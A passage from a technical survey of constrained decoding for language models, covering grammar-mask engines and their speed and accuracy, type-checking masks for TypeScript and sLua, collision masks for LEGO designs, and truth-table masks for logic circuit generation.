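This is how the mask comes out for the text `1` and the text `(1`, leaving spaces aside.

| Token | Terminals | After `1` | After `(1` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `1`, `2`, `12` | number | allowed | allowed |
| `+`, `1+` | number, `+` | allowed | allowed |
| `(` | number, `(` | blocked | blocked |
| `)` | number, `)` | blocked | allowed |
| `)+` | number, `)`, `+` | blocked | allowed |
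| End token | number, end | allowed | blocked |

The lexer is in the same state in both cases. The difference comes from the stack, which is empty after `1` and holds one open parenthesis after `(1`. GreatGramma can decide the first three rows in advance, but it has to check the stack for `)` and `)+`.

Park and colleagues tested the system on simplified grammars for Go, Java and Python. With Llama 3's vocabulary, building the tables took 106 to 171 seconds, and computing each mask took 21 to 30 milliseconds. SynCode, an earlier engine, prepares entries for all sequences of terminals up to a fixed length, including those that no token can produce. On Java and Python, it needed 37 to 46 minutes of preparation and 49 to 71 milliseconds per mask, and on Go it blocked tokens that it should have allowed. Outlines, the library that Louf and colleagues described, was ready in under five seconds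 but took about 13 seconds per mask because its grammar module tested every token during generation.

GreatGramma's lexer always reads the longest terminal it can and looks only one character ahead. In Java, the type `List<List<T>>` ends with two closing brackets, which this lexer would read as the shift operator `>>`, so the mask would block correct code. The Java grammar in the tests avoided the problem by leaving out such types. Bhat and colleagues' proof about GreatGramma also assumes that the lexer reads the longest terminal and looks one character ahead.

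### How fast current engines are

A mask that takes 30 milliseconds is still too slow for most servers. The LLGuidance engine does very little preparation and relies on a fast search of the token tree. The search needs the parser for only 0.1% to 1% of its tests, and the lexer settles the rest. Moskal and colleagues, who built the engine, report an average of about 50 microseconds per mask on a benchmark of JSON schemas, after about 2 milliseconds of preparation. OpenAI had adopted LLGuidance for its structured outputs by May 2025.

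XGrammar, another widely used engine, works out in advance which tokens are always acceptable in each state of the grammar, which never are, and which depend on the stack. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) extended this precomputation to the stack-dependent tokens in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*. They proved that a finite automaton can recognize exactly the stacks on which a given token is acceptable. Combining the automata for all the tokens gives a single automaton that reads the stack once and ends in a state with a precomputed mask. The masks can all be computed in advance because there are only finitely many of them, even though there are infinitely many stacks.

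They compared the average time per mask with Llama 3's vocabulary, in milliseconds:

| Engine | Java | SQL | JSON schemas |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 310 | 325 | 26 |
| GreatGramma | 21 | 21 | 8.6 |
| LLGuidance | 1.4 | 0.83 | 0.073 |
| Parser stack classification | 0.0024 | 0.0026 | 0.0023 |

The fastest method needs the most preparation, which took about 28 seconds for an average JSON schema, 8 minutes for Java, and 78 minutes and 255 gigabytes of memory for SQL. Somebody can prepare the Java grammar once and share the result, but a user with a new schema would wait about half a minute for the first token.

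XGrammar does better on some schemas than it does in this table. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) tested schemas that only list permitted names, and XGrammar took 5 to 10 microseconds per mask while LLGuidance took 73 to 141. Such lists have no nesting, so XGrammar can prepare nearly everything in advance. The way a grammar is written may also affect speed. In *Grammar CPU bound performance*, a discussion on the forum of the model-serving software vLLM, a user reports that a request took 3.5 seconds without constraints, 3.7 with a JSON schema and 18 with a handwritten grammar for the same format. Some masks also take much longer than the typical one. On a subset of SQL, *GRID* (2026) measured a median of 15 microseconds for LLGuidance with the vocabulary of Qwen, a family of Chinese models, but the slowest 1% of masks took 1.2 milliseconds or more.

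Preparation time matters most for agents, models that call external tools such as a calendar or a search engine. Each request may offer different tools and therefore need a different grammar. In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) drew 100 tools at random for each request from a pool of 1,908. No two requests had the same grammar, but about 80% of the grammars' parts had appeared before. XGrammar-2 therefore stores masks for the parts to reuse them, and computes most new masks only when generation reaches them. In tests on tool calls, this cut preparation from more than 1,000 milliseconds to about 10, and whole responses took at most 6% longer than without constraints.

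Other measurements of complete systems also show the slowdown shrinking. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) found that Outlines and the grammar module of llama.cpp roughly doubled the time per token on simple schemas, from 15 to 30 milliseconds. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) predicted a similar slowdown for a recent version of vLLM but measured a factor of only 1.05 to 1.27.

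A grammar can even speed up generation. When only one continuation is possible, such as the name of a required field, the engine can write it without running the network to choose each token. Geng and colleagues measured 6.4 milliseconds per token for Guidance, the library that LLGuidance came from, compared with 15.4 for the same model without constraints. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) reports that the schema forced 28% of the tokens in six JSON extractions. Writing those tokens directly cut LLGuidance's total time from 3.34 to 2.41 seconds.

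### Where the guarantee stops

*Attention Meets Reachability* proves soundness only for outputs that finish with the end token, not for texts cut off at the length limit. Such cuts are more likely because JSON permits any number of spaces and line breaks between terminals. Participants in the vLLM discussion note that small models sometimes write far too many of these when constrained by a grammar, and suggest a token limit. The limit saves computing time, but the user still gets an incomplete object.

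Another gap is between the schema that the user wrote and the part of it that the engine enforces. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 real schemas and recorded how often each engine accepted a schema and how often the output then satisfied it. These are their results for 1,976 medium-sized schemas from GitHub:

| Engine | Accepted the schema | Valid output, all schemas | Valid output, accepted schemas |
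|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 100% | 38% | 38% |
| Guidance | 79% | 69% | 87% |
| llama.cpp | 77% | 57% | 74% |
| XGrammar | 79% | 52% | 66% |
| Outlines | 72% | 29% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 13% | 12% | 92% |

OpenAI's figures come from a different model, and several of the researchers also develop Guidance. Even so, no engine came close to guaranteeing valid output for all these schemas. Outlines failed mostly because it ran out of time, as the test allowed 40 seconds for preparation and 40 for generation. Other failures occurred when an engine accepted a schema but ignored part of it.

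Geng and colleagues also ran the official JSON Schema test suite, which groups its cases into 45 categories. XGrammar refused schemas in three categories but let through invalid objects in 38. Guidance refused schemas in 25 and let through invalid objects in one. When an engine refuses a schema, the user at least knows there is a problem. If it silently drops a rule instead, its outputs may still be valid by construction, but for a larger valid set than the user specified.

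Picard's *Comparing the Quality of Structured Generation Engines*, a more recent comparison by the company .txt, shows the same difference. Picard looked for tokens on which three engines disagreed, then let the engine that allowed the token finish the text to see whether the result was valid. Across up to 5,047 schemas, XGrammar wrongly allowed about 3.4 million tokens and wrongly blocked 91,000, while LLGuidance wrongly allowed 429 and wrongly blocked 1.5 million. XGrammar's errors mostly made its masks unsound, and LLGuidance's mostly made them incomplete. The third engine, .txt's own dotjson, had no errors, but .txt decided which disagreements to excuse as intentional, and the method can't detect a mistake that all three engines share.

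Some missing features are hard to support, while others just haven't been implemented. *STAGE* (2026) found that XGrammar, as used in vLLM, could compile 798 of 851 test schemas. The other 53 used the keywords `format`, `multipleOf` or `uniqueItems`. Enforcing `uniqueItems`, which forbids repeated items in a list, requires keeping track of every earlier item, which a context-free grammar can't do in general. But `multipleOf` is easy to enforce for whole numbers. For example, an automaton with seven states can recognize multiples of 7 by tracking the remainder after each digit.

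Even a perfect mask for the full schema can't ensure that the values are correct. If a user asks about the weather in Rome, `{"city":"Paris","days":3,"unit":"C"}` is wrong but still satisfies a weather schema. Li and colleagues, who developed parser stack classification, tested how often small models' first JSON answer exactly matched the correct one. For Llama 3.2 1B, the rate was 55.6% without a mask, 56.6% with a grammar for JSON in general and 68.7% with a grammar for the specific schema. The schema grammar removed many errors, such as wrong field names, but nearly a third of the answers were still wrong.

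Larger models make fewer structural errors, so a grammar mask helps them less and sometimes makes their output worse. *STAGE* trained a 4-billion-parameter model to produce JSON from source texts, which raised the share of correct values by 22 points. Adding XGrammar's mask to the trained model then lowered that share by two points and schema validity by four. A sound and complete mask could lower validity only if some runs failed or didn't finish, so XGrammar probably blocked some correct tokens, as *STAGE* suggests.

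In *ExtractBench* (2026), which tests the extraction of data from long documents, GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0% when OpenAI's structured mode enforced the schema. The mask may have led the model to write text it would rarely have written by itself. *ExtractBench* suggests instead that tracking the grammar may compete with the model's attention to the document, but this is less likely because the engine tracks the grammar outside the network.

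## Constraints a grammar cannot express: types, scope and geometry

A grammar mask can guarantee that a program parses, but many programs that parse still don't compile. Here is one in the language TypeScript:

```
let age: number = 30;
let city: string = "Rome";
parseInt(age);
```

The first two lines declare variables and give their types, the kinds of value they can hold. The third line calls `parseInt`, which turns text into a whole number. Its argument must be a string, so the compiler rejects `age`. The compiler would also reject `parseInt(town)`, because no line declares `town`, but it would accept `parseInt(city)`. In a grammar, all three calls are the same sequence of terminals: a name, `(`, a name, `)` and `;`.

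Writing the variable names into the grammar would work only for a fixed list. With ten permitted names, each either undeclared or declared as a number, a string or a boolean (true or false), the grammar would have to distinguish 4^10 situations, about a million. Programmers can invent names of any length, so no fixed list can cover them all. A pushdown automaton's stack doesn't solve the problem, because reading back the letters of `city` would return them in reverse order and erase them from the stack. No context-free grammar can require a later word to repeat an arbitrary earlier one, a general result proved in textbooks.

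Compilers solve this with a symbol table, a list of the declared names and their types. *AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) adds such a table to a grammar by using attribute grammars, introduced by Knuth in 1968, in which each rule has instructions for computing extra values. The rule for a declaration adds the new name to the table and passes the table on to the next statement, and the rule for a name looks up its type. By line 3 of the example, the table contains `age: number` and `city: string`, so the lookup shows that `age` has the wrong type.

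A compiler checks types in finished programs, but a mask has to work on unfinished ones. Nagy and colleagues give the example of `1 + myString`. In a language that forbids adding a number to a string, this is an error if the expression ends there, but it is still a viable prefix because it can continue as `1 + myString.length`, which adds two numbers.

### An automaton that tracks types

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a type-checking mask for a core part of TypeScript. The mask uses a prefix automaton, in which every reachable state has a path to an accepting state, so any text the automaton can read in full is a viable prefix.

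The automaton creates its states as it reads. Each state records the variables declared so far, their types and the type that the current expression must have. Where an existing variable must come next, the only transitions are those that spell out declared names. Suppose the variables are `x`, a number, and `xy`, a string. After the letter `x`, the name could still be either variable, but after `xy` it can only be the string.

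It is harder to judge an expression that has the wrong type so far but might still get the right one. Mündler and colleagues trace this unfinished program:

```
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The variable `num` is a number, and `parseInt` needs a string. The mask searches a graph in which the nodes are types and the edges are operations that turn one type into another. One edge from "number" is the member `toString`, which leads to the type "function that takes no arguments and returns a string". Calling that function leads to "string", the required type. The text is therefore viable, and the model may write `.toString()`.

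| Continuation | Grammar mask | Type mask | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | blocked | blocked | The parenthesis is still open |
| `ber` | allowed | blocked | No variable has the name `number` |
| `()` | allowed | blocked | A number is not a function |
| `, 10)` | allowed | blocked | The first argument would be a number |
| `.toString()` | allowed | allowed | The first argument becomes a string |

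CodeLlama 34B, an open-weight model, wrote `, 10)` without the type mask and `.toString()` with it.

The search could go on forever, because some operations produce ever more complex types. Every TypeScript value has a member `valueOf`, a function that returns the value. That function is also a value, so it has its own `valueOf`, and so on. Mündler and colleagues therefore cut off the search at types much more complex than the starting type and the goal. The search can then miss some routes, but every route it reports exists, so the mask is sound but incomplete.

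Testing every token in the vocabulary took more than five minutes per program. The system instead draws a token from the model's distribution and tests only that one. If the token fails, the system sets that token's probability to zero and draws again, which gives the valid tokens the same probabilities as a full mask would. For the smallest model, the first draw was valid 99.4% of the time. Generation took 39% longer on one set of problems and 52% longer on another.

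### Fewer compilation errors, slightly more correct programs

Mündler and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on the short programming problems in HumanEval and MBPP. Only about 6% of the compilation errors were syntax errors. When the models wrote programs from descriptions, the type mask cut the number that failed to compile by an average of 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. A perfect grammar mask would have cut it by at most 9.0% and 4.9%.

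The share of programs that passed their tests rose by much less, a relative 3.5%. The increase was 5.0% for translating programs from Python and 37.0% for repairing programs that had failed to compile. One reason for the small gain is that most programs already compiled. For Gemma 2 27B, only 15 of 636 HumanEval programs failed to compile.

A program that compiles can still be wrong. Of the 21 additional programs that compiled for Qwen2.5 32B, 15 passed their tests. For the much weaker Gemma 2 2B, the published figures imply that only about 15 of 99 passed. A weak model that gets a type wrong has often made other mistakes that the mask doesn't fix.

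Many of the remaining compilation errors came from programs the model never finished writing. In one case, the mask stopped CodeLlama from using the member `sort` on a number. The model generated `toString` instead, then kept adding string operations until it reached its output limit. Although every token was legal, the guarantee did not apply because it covers only complete programs.

The test procedure also favoured the mask. Mündler and colleagues' implementation covers only part of TypeScript, so they kept every unconstrained program that compiled and used the mask only to regenerate the rest. The results therefore show how well the mask fixes programs that failed to compile, but not how often it would block a correct token in a program that would have compiled without it.

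### Grammars filled in as the program grows

*Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) still uses context-free grammars but builds new ones as the program grows. Its language, sLua, is a restricted version of the scripting language Lua in which every variable has a declared type. The sLua grammar is split into small templates with gaps. The template for a string expression, for example, allows one or more items joined by `..`, where each item is quoted text, a string expression in parentheses, or a gap. The parser fills the gap with the names currently in scope that can lead to a string.

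Suppose the model has written `local title: string =` and the scope contains `name`, a string, and `level`, a number. The declared type selects the string template, which allows `name` but not `level`. The model can still use `level` by calling a function that converts numbers to strings, and the parser opens a number template for the function's argument. When the statement ends, `title` joins the scope and can fill gaps in later templates.

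When several templates could apply, the system keeps a parser for each and discards those that fail on the next piece of text. These parsers form a tree, which could grow large in some languages but stays small in sLua because the type always comes before the value.

This method guarantees that every finished sLua program uses only names in scope and uses them with the right types. Li and colleagues built a game, *Dungeon Crawl Infinite*, in which a model writes scripts for new abilities during play, when no programmer is there to fix a crash. For this game, they prove the stronger guarantee that every finished script terminates and runs without errors.

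The proof depends on removing features from the language. Functions can't call themselves, `while` loops stop after 100 iterations, and there are no lists for a script to read past the end of. The game's functions also prevent a common kind of crash, in which a script uses something that isn't there. A script can't fetch the character on a square directly, because the square might be empty. It has to pass an action to `WithActorAt`, which carries out the action only if it finds a character.

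The proof doesn't guarantee that the model will ever finish writing a script. Li and colleagues counted any output of more than 1,500 tokens as a failure, and all of their method's failures were of this kind. The proof also doesn't show that an ability is any good. To test quality, they generated 80 sets of abilities with each system, let the systems correct failed scripts, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade the results out of 100. The constrained model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, produced usable scripts most often, but only 33 of its sets scored 90 or more, compared with 38 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet without constraints, though the grading may have been biased towards Claude's own output.

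### What no mask can decide

Removing features is one response to a limit on every general-purpose programming language. Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, concerns properties that depend only on what a program does, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

For example, suppose a checker could decide whether any given program ever prints `ok`. Silencing the output of a program Q and adding a last line that prints `ok` gives a new program that prints `ok` exactly when Q finishes. The checker could therefore decide whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

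Guaranteeing behaviour therefore requires a compromise. One option is to restrict the language, as sLua does. Logic circuits without feedback are even more restricted. They have no loops and finitely many possible inputs, so a program can check exactly what they compute. Another option is to guarantee a weaker property, such as being well typed. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent a compiler from checking this, because it depends on the program's text, but a well-typed program can still return the wrong answer or run forever.

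A further difficulty for masks is that a property can be easy to check in complete objects but impossible to decide for prefixes. Suppose the valid texts are true statements of the form "Q finishes within *n* steps", where Q is a program. A computer can check a complete statement by running Q for *n* steps. But the prefix "Q finishes within" can be completed to a true statement only if Q eventually finishes, which no general procedure can decide.

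Nagy and colleagues report that no mask can be both sound and complete for the typing rules they enforce on a subset of TypeScript. They chose a complete mask and rely on a final check of each program to catch the invalid ones it lets through. Mündler and colleagues chose a sound mask, which blocks some valid programs.

Maghera and colleagues leave this choice to the user. Their system, AGDecode, enforces safety rules on programs in the language C, including this fragment:

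```
int *x = malloc(sizeof(int));
*x = 16 / num;
```

The first line requests memory. The second line is an error if that request fails, which leaves `x` null, or if `num` is zero. The mask should block these operations unless the program has already ruled out both cases. To check whether a prefix is viable, AGDecode translates the question into logic and passes it to an automatic solver, which can return yes, no or unknown. If the result is unknown, blocking the token makes the mask sound but incomplete, while allowing it lets generation continue but may lead to a dead end.

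In tests with CodeLlama 13B, the solver timed out after five seconds in 22% to 25% of checks. Maghera and colleagues allowed the token in these cases and relied on later checks to catch errors. But their prototype can't go back and replace a token, so it can't recover when a later check fails. For example, the model often wrote `*` to read from a pointer before testing that the pointer was safe, and this almost always led to a dead end. Most timeouts happened mid-expression, when many continuations were still possible, so checking at the end of each statement may be more practical.

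Some systems enforce the easier rules during generation and check the rest once the object is finished. Ma, Lai and colleagues used this approach in *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* to generate engineering models of railways. Only 23 of 72 runs met all the requirements at first, and 51 did after a language model repaired the output using the checker's error reports. The final check has to include the original request, since a repair could otherwise remove an error by deleting something the user asked for.

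### Bricks that must not collide

Geometric rules also depend on everything generated so far. *BriConstrain* (Magar, Hertz and colleagues, 2026) adds a mask to language models that write LEGO designs one part at a time. For each new part, the model specifies its type, the earlier part it attaches to, and how the two connect. No two parts may occupy the same space.

The system can't test every placement, because the catalogue contains more than 24,000 parts and some joints can turn to any angle. So the model chooses the new part and the earlier part it will attach to, and the mask mainly restricts how they connect. A table prepared in advance lists ways to join the two types of part. The system tests each of these against the current build, discards those that cause a collision, and allows only tokens that lead to one of the remaining connections. Another rule, the parent veto, blocks the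 choice of an earlier part if the new part has no valid way to attach to it.

Magar and colleagues tested two formats, each with its own model. BrickNet names the connectors that join two parts, while their own format, ICLF, gives the new part's position and rotation in numbers. The caption score is another model's estimate of how well pictures of the build match the requested description.

| Method | BrickNet: invalid parts | BrickNet: builds without collisions | ICLF: invalid parts | ICLF: builds without collisions | ICLF: caption score |
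|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 23.7% | 30.9% | 27.3% | 14.6% | 0.296 |
| Grammar only | 24.8% | 29.1% | 34.1% | 7.4% | 0.279 |
| Grammar and placement mask | 7.4% | 47.4% | 12.1% | 31.4% | 0.292 |
| The same with parent veto | 0.5% | 90.8% | 5.8% | 65.2% | 0.262 |
| Up to eight tries per part | 2.7% | 74.3% | 11.1% | 32.8% | 0.340 |

The full method left fewer invalid parts than retrying and took less time. But on ICLF the caption score fell from 0.296 to 0.262, while retrying raised it to 0.340. Most of the fall came with the parent veto, which may have moved parts to places where they fit but didn't suit the design. On BrickNet, the caption score hardly changed.

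These results show a large reduction in invalid parts, but the method doesn't guarantee a valid build. The mask doesn't restrict the type of the new part, so the model can commit to a part that has no known valid placement. The system then falls back on the grammar alone, which allows placements that collide. On BrickNet, 386 of the 388 remaining invalid parts came from this fallback. A model with random weights could choose such parts repeatedly, so the method fails the test for validity by construction.

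The collision test is also inexact. Magar and colleagues checked the BrickNet results with a second program that the mask had not used, and it marked 4.2% of parts as invalid instead of 0.5%. Even an exact test would cover only collisions, and a build without them can still fall over.

A softer version of the mask lowers the probability of disallowed connections instead of setting it to zero. The model can then still produce a disallowed connection if it gives it a high enough probability, which could help because the table misses about 4% of the connections in real designs. However, about 70% of the parts that the BrickNet model placed using disallowed connections collided with others, even though it had typically given the disallowed tokens a probability above 99%.

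A sound mask for collisions should be possible, because any build without collisions is already valid and the sampler can always stop there. Before the model picks a type of part, the mask would have to block every type that fits nowhere. This would require testing many types against every part already placed, at each step, with a collision test that never misses an overlap.

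## Logic circuits that must compute the required function

No mask can check the full behaviour of every program in a general-purpose language, but a mask can do so for logic circuits without feedback. A truth table describes everything such a circuit does, with one row for each of the 2^N combinations of its N binary inputs. Analogue circuits, which work with continuous voltages, have no such table. The Circuit Transformer, Li and colleagues' circuit generator from the opening section, uses the truth table to decide which tokens to allow.

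The user supplies a function f with N inputs, and the generator has to write a circuit whose output equals f on all 2^N rows of its truth table. A textbook method always produces a correct circuit by building one group of gates for each row where f is 1 and joining the groups with OR gates, but the circuit is usually much larger than necessary. Li and colleagues wanted an encoding that could represent every correct circuit, including the small ones that chip designers need, and no incorrect ones. In their tests, the model reads a correct circuit and tries to write a smaller one that computes the same function.

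### Working back from the output

Engineers usually describe a circuit from the inputs forward, so a half-written description has no output to compare with f. The Circuit Transformer instead starts at the output, with a single placeholder that stands for the entire circuit. Each token replaces one placeholder with an input, an inverted input, or a gate that has two new placeholders as its own inputs. The circuit is complete when no placeholders remain. A gate is either AND, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, or NAND, which outputs the opposite. For a circuit with N inputs, there are therefore 2N + 2 distinct tokens.

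To evaluate an unfinished circuit, the program gives every placeholder the value U, for "unknown", and uses three-valued logic. The AND of 0 and U is 0, because the unknown input can't change the result. The AND of 1 and U, the AND of U and U, and the inverse of U are all U. The program can therefore determine some rows of the output long before the circuit is complete.

The mask tries each token and compares the resulting output with f. A row where the output is U counts as a match. If any row has a 0 where f requires 1, or a 1 where f requires 0, the mask blocks the token. This never rules out a correct circuit, because filling in the placeholders can't change a known value.

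### Exclusive or, token by token

The exclusive or (XOR) of *a* and *b* is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One circuit for it is AND(NAND(a, b), NAND(not-a, not-b)). The first NAND rules out both inputs being 1, and the second rules out both being 0. The generator completes a gate's left input before starting on the right, so it writes this circuit as AND, NAND, a, b, NAND, not-a, not-b.

The table shows the seven steps. The output column gives the values for *ab* = 00, 01, 10 and 11, which must end up as 0, 1, 1, 0. The mask allows AND and NAND at every step, so the table lists only the allowed inputs.

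| Circuit so far | Output | Inputs allowed | Inputs blocked | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | U U U U | none | all four | AND |
| AND(U, U) | U U U U | none | all four | NAND |
| AND(NAND(U, U), U) | U U U U | all four | none | a |
| AND(NAND(a, U), U) | U U U U | b, not-a | a, not-b | b |
| AND(NAND(a, b), U) | U U U 0 | none | all four | NAND |
| AND(NAND(a, b), NAND(U, U)) | U U U 0 | not-a, not-b | a, b | not-a |
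| AND(NAND(a, b), NAND(not-a, U)) | U U 1 0 | not-b | a, b, not-a | not-b |
| AND(NAND(a, b), NAND(not-a, not-b)) | 0 1 1 0 | | | finished |

After the first AND, the mask blocks all four inputs. If *a* fed this gate, the output would be 0 whenever *a* is 0, including for *ab* = 01, where it must be 1. Each of the other three would also force a 0 for either 01 or 10. Inside the NAND that comes next, the mask allows every input, because a 0 there only makes the NAND output 1, and the outer AND still depends on its other input.

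In the fourth step, the mask blocks *a* and not-b because both are 1 for *ab* = 10, which would make the NAND 0 and force a wrong output on that row. The mask allows not-a, even though NAND(a, not-a) is always 1, because the other side of the AND could still compute XOR by itself. The circuit would then be wasteful but correct.

### Why there are no dead ends

Li and colleagues take their approach from Knuth's work on backtracking search and list four properties that the encoding needs. The first two make step-by-step testing possible. Inheritability is Knuth's requirement that every earlier stage of a passing circuit also passes. Incrementality means that testing one more token takes little computation when the circuit has passed so far. Third, some token is always allowed, so the sampler never has to backtrack. The fourth property, completeness, means that every correct circuit has a sequence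 of tokens that produces it.

The appendix proves the third property by noting that a new AND or NAND gate has two placeholders as inputs, so its output is U on every row, like the placeholder it replaced. The circuit's output therefore doesn't change, and the mask can always allow both gates.

This shows that the sampler can always continue, but not that it can ever stop adding gates. It can always finish because each placeholder appears in only one place. On any row where the output is U, some placeholder values therefore make it 0 and others make it 1, so we can choose values that give the required output on each row separately. The values chosen for each placeholder form a truth table, and AND and NAND gates can produce any truth table. In the fifth step above, for example, the placeholder must be 0, 1 and 1 on the first three rows and can be either value on the fourth, and NAND(not-a,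 not-b) gives 0, 1, 1, 1.

Every partial circuit that passes the test can therefore become a correct circuit, so the mask is sound as well as complete.

But this argument assumes unlimited length. The mask doesn't account for how many tokens remain, like the bracket sampler that opens brackets without leaving room to close them. To be both sound and complete under a length limit, the mask would need the length of the shortest circuit that could fill each gap. *GraphBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for machine learning on graphs, notes that finding a smallest circuit is NP-hard. No known method is therefore fast in every case.

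### Shared gates and the cost of each mask

Replacing placeholders produces a tree, in which each gate feeds only one other gate. Real circuits save space by letting a gate feed several others. To turn such a circuit into tokens, the program copies each shared gate, and everything that feeds it, once for each use. When generating, it merges gates with the same truth table, even if they are built differently. Neither step changes what the circuit computes. For a circuit with several outputs, the program generates one tree per output and then merges gates across the trees.

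The copies can make the sequences very long. A circuit that tests whether an odd number of its eight inputs are 1 needs seven XORs, which take 21 gates with sharing but 127 tokens as a tree built from the XOR pattern above. With 16 inputs, the counts rise to 45 gates and 511 tokens.

The other limit is the number of rows. The simplest way to compute a mask is to evaluate the entire circuit on every row for every candidate token. Li and colleagues avoid most of this work by storing the truth tables of finished parts. They start with the truth tables of all the possible inputs and follow the path from the placeholder to the output, combining the tables at each gate with the table of the gate's other input. In the last step of the XOR example, not-b has the table 1, 0, 1, 0. Its AND with not-a is 1, 0, 0, 0, which the NAND inverts to 0, 1, 1, 1. The AND of that with the stored table for NAND(a,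 b), which is 1, 1, 1, 0, is 0, 1, 1, 0, as required.

For a placeholder at depth *d*, this takes on the order of N·2^N·*d* operations. With eight inputs, each level involves 4,096 values (16 candidates × 256 rows). The number of values per level rises to about 42 million with 20 inputs and about 64 billion with 30.

For circuits with eight inputs, the mask accounts for only 6% of the running time. The average time per circuit still rises from 0.010 seconds without the mask to 0.018 seconds with it, because the mask also makes some sequences longer.

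### The experiments

Li and colleagues cite two studies of earlier neural generators in which 16% to 70% of the circuits violated their specification, depending on the model and dataset. They trained their own 88-million-parameter model on most of a set of 15 million random circuits, each with eight inputs and two outputs. The target circuits came from Resyn2, a standard sequence of size-reducing steps in the circuit design program ABC. Training took 75 hours on one consumer graphics card.

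They tested the model on 10,240 new random circuits, averaging 25.8 gates, and on 10,240 pieces of circuits from a 2023 design contest, averaging 18.0. For comparison, they trained two models of the same design on other notations. One used Boolean chains, which number the gates and list each gate's two inputs, and the other used AIGER, a common circuit file format. Neither model used a mask. Beam search, which keeps several candidate sequences at once, improved their results.

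| Method | Random: failed | Contest: failed | Random: wrong function | Contest: wrong function | Random: average gates | Contest: average gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean chain | 5.07% | 11.36% | 5.07% | 11.26% | 15.25 | 17.24 |
| Boolean chain, 128 beams | 1.91% | 5.97% | 1.91% | 5.94% | 14.87 | 17.15 |
| AIGER | 4.32% | 8.35% | 4.32% | 7.77% | 15.14 | 17.19 |
| AIGER, 128 beams | 1.71% | 4.24% | 1.71% | 3.99% | 14.86 | 17.12 |
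| Circuit Transformer, no mask | 2.59% | 6.56% | 2.59% | 6.54% | 14.95 | 17.13 |
| Circuit Transformer | 1.14% | 4.76% | 0% | 0% | 14.79 | 17.17 |
| The same, 10 search rounds | 0.20% | 2.83% | 0% | 0% | 14.02 | 16.92 |
| The same, 100 search rounds | 0.17% | 2.63% | 0% | 0% | 13.73 | 16.73 |
| Resyn2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14.56 | 16.82 |

The zeros follow from the mask, so the tests could only have revealed a mistake in the argument or the code. All the masked model's failures were circuits still unfinished at 200 tokens. In the example Li and colleagues print, the model repeats nearly identical groups of gates and never completes them.

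The mask turned many wrong answers into unfinished ones, which are better because the user can tell that they failed and keep the original circuit. The model always takes the most probable allowed token, so if the unmasked model writes a correct circuit, adding the mask changes nothing. Assuming that the masked and unmasked versions have the same weights, the mask corrected just over half of the failures on random circuits and about a quarter of those on contest circuits.

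The average sizes also allow a comparison between masking and checking circuits after generation. Li and colleagues count each failure at the size of the original circuit, which a user would keep if an unmasked model's output failed a test on all 256 rows. By this measure, the mask reduced the average size by 0.16 gates on the random set and increased it by 0.04 on the contest set. With a single attempt and a test this quick, generating without the mask and checking afterwards works about as well as masking and takes less time.

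The guarantee may be more useful for search. The last two versions of the Circuit Transformer use Monte Carlo tree search, which tries continuations, scores the results and explores the promising ones further. The mask keeps every finished attempt correct, so the score only has to count gates. With 100 rounds, the model produced a smaller circuit than Resyn2, the tool it was trained to imitate, in 47% of the random cases and 27% of the contest cases. It took about 2.1 seconds per circuit, compared with less than 0.01 for Resyn2. Li and colleagues didn't run the same search without the mask or give conventional tools equal time, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the guarantee.

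### Generators without a functional mask

Quantum circuits have an equally strict requirement. A quantum circuit is a sequence of gates acting on quantum bits, or qubits, and a matrix with 2^n rows and columns describes the effect of a circuit on n qubits. Two circuits are equivalent if their matrices match, apart from a factor that no measurement can detect. Saeedi, Richter and Hartke (2026), in *When Close Enough Is Not Enough*, trained a 44.8-million-parameter model to rewrite circuits of three to six qubits with fewer T gates, which take many resources to run on error-corrected machines. The model learned from PyZX, a conventional optimizer, and had no mask to enforce the circuit's function.

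All the model's outputs were well formed, and they contained an average of 2.89 T gates, close to PyZX's 2.83. But when the model wrote one circuit per problem, only 7% were equivalent to the original. Generating 100 candidates and testing each raised this to 21%, and increasing the training data from 200,000 to 500,000 examples raised it to 39.5%. Success depended strongly on the length of PyZX's answer:

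| Gates in PyZX's circuit | One attempt | 100 candidates | 100 candidates, more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 62.5% | 87.5% | 93.8% |
| 10–14 | 8.0% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| 15–25 | 0% | 8.4% | 23.4% |
| 26 or more | 0% | 0% | 3.7% |

These rates come from 200 of the 500 circuits in the test set, and the published percentages imply that only 16 of the 200 were in the shortest group. The decline with length is still too steep to be due to chance.

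Saeedi and colleagues attribute it to "autoregressive drift", in which an early mistake becomes part of the text the model predicts from, and errors accumulate. In their tests, the typical output departed from PyZX's circuit within the first gate or two, but that isn't necessarily a mistake, because many different circuits are equivalent. The model could also undo a wrong gate later, because the gate set includes the inverse of every gate in it.

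This also means that a mask like the Circuit Transformer's would do little here. Any sequence of these gates can still be extended into a correct circuit, so a sound and complete mask would never block a gate. It could only block the end token until the matrices matched, and the model might never produce a match.

*ShortCircuit* (Tsaras, Grosnit and colleagues, 2024) builds a logic circuit from the inputs forward, adding one AND gate at a time to the gates already built. It stops when the newest gate's truth table matches the target or its exact opposite. A circuit completed this way is always correct, but the system can reach its step limit first. It succeeded on 98% of its test functions with eight inputs and one output, and its circuits were 18.6% smaller than ABC's.

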